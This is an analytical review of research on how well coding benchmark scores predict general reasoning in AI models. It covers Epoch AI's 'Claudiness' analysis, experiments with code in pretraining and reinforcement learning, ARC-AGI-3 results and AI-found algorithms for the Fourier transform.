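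Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why a single number summarizes a model's benchmark scores so well. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all. If a company hires programmers to write coding exercises and lawyers to write legal ones, its model's coding and legal scores will rise together even if neither kind of practice helps with the other.

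Epoch AI looked for evidence using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of benchmarks that capture the most variation in scores. The first combination captured about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, which is expected under either explanation. The second captured much less and was barely distinguishable from noise. It gave positive weights to tests of agents that operate computers and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Claude models scored highest on it, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". Epoch AI considers this slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

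Epoch AI later isolated coding more directly by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope but recalculating a model's capability from software benchmarks alone, or from mathematics benchmarks alone (*Domain-specific ECI*). *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Claude models consistently did better on software than their general index would predict, and worse on mathematics. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, though, the mathematics figure was within one point of the general index. A coding score would therefore have overstated how good earlier Claude models were at mathematics compared with their rivals, but not by much for the later ones.

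This comparison probably understates how far coding can diverge from other abilities, because the general index includes the coding benchmarks. It also can't show whether coding has improved faster than everything else, because Epoch AI rescales the software and mathematics versions to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

Epoch AI cautions that the measures that show reasoning models speeding up progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have targeted both fields, and computers can check the answers automatically. Performance on tasks that are harder to check may not have improved as quickly.

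Both explanations are probably partly true. If general ability matters more, a high coding score is good evidence about reasoning even in subjects the model wasn't trained on, but if separate investments matter more, it is evidence only about subjects the developer has also invested in.

### Adding code to the training data

The best-known experiments on code in pretraining date from 2024 and used models far smaller than today's. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from 0% to 100%. On 11 benchmarks of reasoning in ordinary language, the model with 25% code did best, with a relative gain of 3.4% over the model with no code (as from 50 to 51.7). Performance stayed steady up to 75% code, but the model trained only on code scored 18.3% lower than the one with none.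 Scores for world knowledge fell by 3.4% at 25% code and by 31% at 75%, presumably because code had replaced text about the world.

The order of the training data also mattered. A model trained first mostly on code and then mostly on text beat a text-only model on language reasoning by 8.8%, with the same total amount of training. Aryabumi and colleagues conclude that code helps models generalize far beyond programming.

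Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, found a more mixed pattern with models of about 374 million parameters. In some experiments they replaced text with code, and in others they added code to a fixed amount of text. More code helped with arithmetic and with tasks whose answers have a formal structure, such as translating "A hedgehog ate the cake" into logical notation, but it could hurt on tasks that required world knowledge or sensitivity to grammar.

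A much larger experiment, reported in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), challenges the idea that code itself improves reasoning. Zhao, Fang and colleagues built a training collection of 10 trillion tokens and separated standalone programs, with their comments removed, from text that mixes code with explanations. They then compared models trained with and without the standalone programs, keeping the mixed text in both. Adding the programs greatly improved coding but lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks by 14.38%. Scores fell most on hard problems and barely changed on simple word problems. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gains in earlier studies came partly from text that combines code, language and mathematics. Petty and colleagues had already speculated that the descriptions accompanying code might matter.

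The 14.38% shows that standalone code contributes less to mathematical ability than the material that replaced it. It doesn't show that learning to program damages mathematical ability, because Zhao and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed, so when they removed the programs they added more of everything else, including mathematics. If programs made up 20% of the data and mathematics 10%, for example, removing the programs would raise the share of mathematics to 12.5%, giving the model a quarter more practice at it.

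The effect may also depend on the kind of reasoning. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports strong negative correlations between the share of code in the training data and scores on two tests of physical common sense (−0.94 and −0.77) in billion-parameter models, and weaker positive correlations for social reasoning. These results come from only nine data mixtures and, according to the paper, small-scale results may not carry over to larger models.

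### What a model takes from code

Where code does help other reasoning, the benefit may come from its orderly layout of steps rather than from learning what programs do. A recipe or a proof could also supply such a layout. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small existing models on 120,000 programming exercises with altered solutions. They renamed variables, removed spacing, shuffled comments or rewrote the programs as pseudocode, an informal outline of the steps. Across 3,331 experiments, damaging the structure of the code generally hurt performance more than damaging its meaning, especially on mathematics and coding tasks. Pseudocode and flowcharts could work as well as real code, and even code with misleading comments remained competitive.

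In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) worked backwards from a model's answers to the training documents that influenced them. Retraining a model without each document would take far too much computation, so they used influence functions to estimate how much each document changed the probability of a given answer. They applied the method to two models and 5 million documents, with 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model.

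For the factual questions, the answer often appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents, 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, it appeared only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. Instead, the influential documents tended to show how to do the calculation. When the question asked for the slope of a line, for example, one of them was a JavaScript function that computes

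m = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

from any two points. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers. Code was overrepresented among the most influential documents, including those that made the right answer less likely.

The models seem to have learned a procedure from many examples and applied it to new numbers, as most people do when they calculate a slope. This takes more than copying an answer but less than inventing a method. However, the questions were simple, the documents were a small sample of the training data, and influence carried over only between questions of the same type. The study therefore shows that models can learn a calculation from code, but it doesn't show that they learn general reasoning from it.

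A more recent experiment suggests that some procedural learning transfers widely. In *Procedural Pretraining*, models began with a small amount of abstract procedural data, as little as 0.1% of the total, before ordinary training. They then needed only 55% as much English text, 67% as much code or 86% as much informal mathematics to reach the same pretraining loss. But lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed.

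### Practice with rewards

Reinforcement learning on code seems to help most with subjects that resemble code. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared existing models before and after such training. Those trained only on code improved by 9.49% on coding tasks and by 15.44% on mathematics. But models trained on code, mathematics or both got worse by an average of 0.27% on tasks that depend heavily on knowledge. Training on algorithmic puzzles in *REASONING GYM* (2025) also improved mathematics scores, by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry, although the models had not practiced either.

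Other studies found less transfer, even between related subjects. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), training on mathematics barely improved HumanEval scores or answers to science questions, and it made larger models worse at a logic puzzle. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, had raised a model's HumanEval score by 24 points by training it only on mathematics. The results may differ because the models started with different amounts of unused coding ability.

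*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) supports that explanation. Reinforcement learning on other subjects improved performance in mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining data, but helped little with logic, simulation and questions about tables, which are less common. Even in mathematics and code, scores rose much less on the harder benchmarks than on the easier ones. Reinforcement learning on one subject may therefore mostly help a model use what it learned about another in pretraining.

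A fall in scores outside code can also be misleading. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on code had contrasting effects on two versions of the same model. The version that had not yet learned to follow instructions picked up rigid formatting habits from the code, so the test often couldn't extract its answers to other questions. Its lower scores may therefore not reflect worse reasoning.

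None of these training experiments fully settles how strongly a coding score indicates general reasoning. A score can predict an ability that training on code did not cause, just as a good mark in Latin may predict a good mark in physics because both reflect diligence. Conversely, training on code could improve other reasoning even if coding benchmarks were too easy to show which models had benefited most.

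### Unfamiliar games

Epoch AI suggests testing the deep explanation by checking whether models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on an unusual, uncontaminated one. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a reasonable candidate. It consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to infer by playing. People could solve all of them, while leading models scored under 1%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both strong models of that period, solve almost 80% of SWE-bench Verified.

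High coding scores in early 2026 were therefore poor evidence of this kind of reasoning. But every model scored near zero, so the results could not show whether models with higher coding scores were closer to succeeding. Epoch AI also points to a selection effect, since benchmarks attract more attention when top models do badly on them. One striking failure doesn't establish how well coding scores predict performance on unusual tasks in general.

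The gap closed quickly. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Astra gained almost 30 points from a change of setup, so a low score on these games, as on the esoteric languages, can partly reflect the test conditions.

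The rapid improvement fits both of Epoch AI's explanations. A general ability may have improved enough for the games, or developers may have trained models specifically for this kind of task after the benchmark drew attention to it. Testing models on new games of a different kind would help distinguish the two. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced one such test in July, a complex board game called EBR-bench, and reported that models struggled to learn from experience. Newer models may well do better.

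### Algorithms that nobody had found

The contest problem Substring 2 called for a standard algorithm, the fast Fourier transform. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that improves on it. The fast Fourier transform takes roughly n log n steps for n numbers, and the new algorithm takes very slightly fewer, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*. OpenAI published a similar improvement for multiplying large integers. David Harvey, a mathematician who helped discover the n log n method for multiplication, notes that experts widely believed that method was the best possible.

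On November 24 OpenAI went further and proved exactly how fast the number of operations needed for the Fourier transform must grow in the standard linear-circuit model, which counts simple arithmetic operations. Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the number grows as about n√(log n), and that a computer has checked the proof. For about a million numbers, log₂ n is 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the count falls from roughly 21 million to 4.7 million. Both figures leave out constant factors, which determine whether the new method is faster in practice.

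These systems could not have copied the solutions, because nobody had found them, and experts had thought one of the results impossible. The systems surely used known techniques, as human mathematicians do, but this is still novel problem solving, so AI can do more than continue familiar patterns.

This does not show that ordinary coding benchmarks measure the same ability. A score is evidence of an ability only to the extent that models with the ability are more likely to achieve it than models without it. Suppose 90% of models that can solve new problems score at least 95% on HumanEval, but so do 60% of models that can't. If a model was equally likely to be of either kind beforehand, a score of at least 95% raises the probability that it can solve new problems only from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. The score is equally weak evidence even when the model can in fact solve them.

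Researchers could measure the connection by giving many models the same unsolved problems, with equal time and computing power, and comparing their success rates with their coding scores. Published discoveries can't provide this comparison because they don't include the failed attempts. They also come from mathematics and computer science, where a proof or a program can be checked, so they are weak evidence of how well a coding score predicts judgment in law or medicine.
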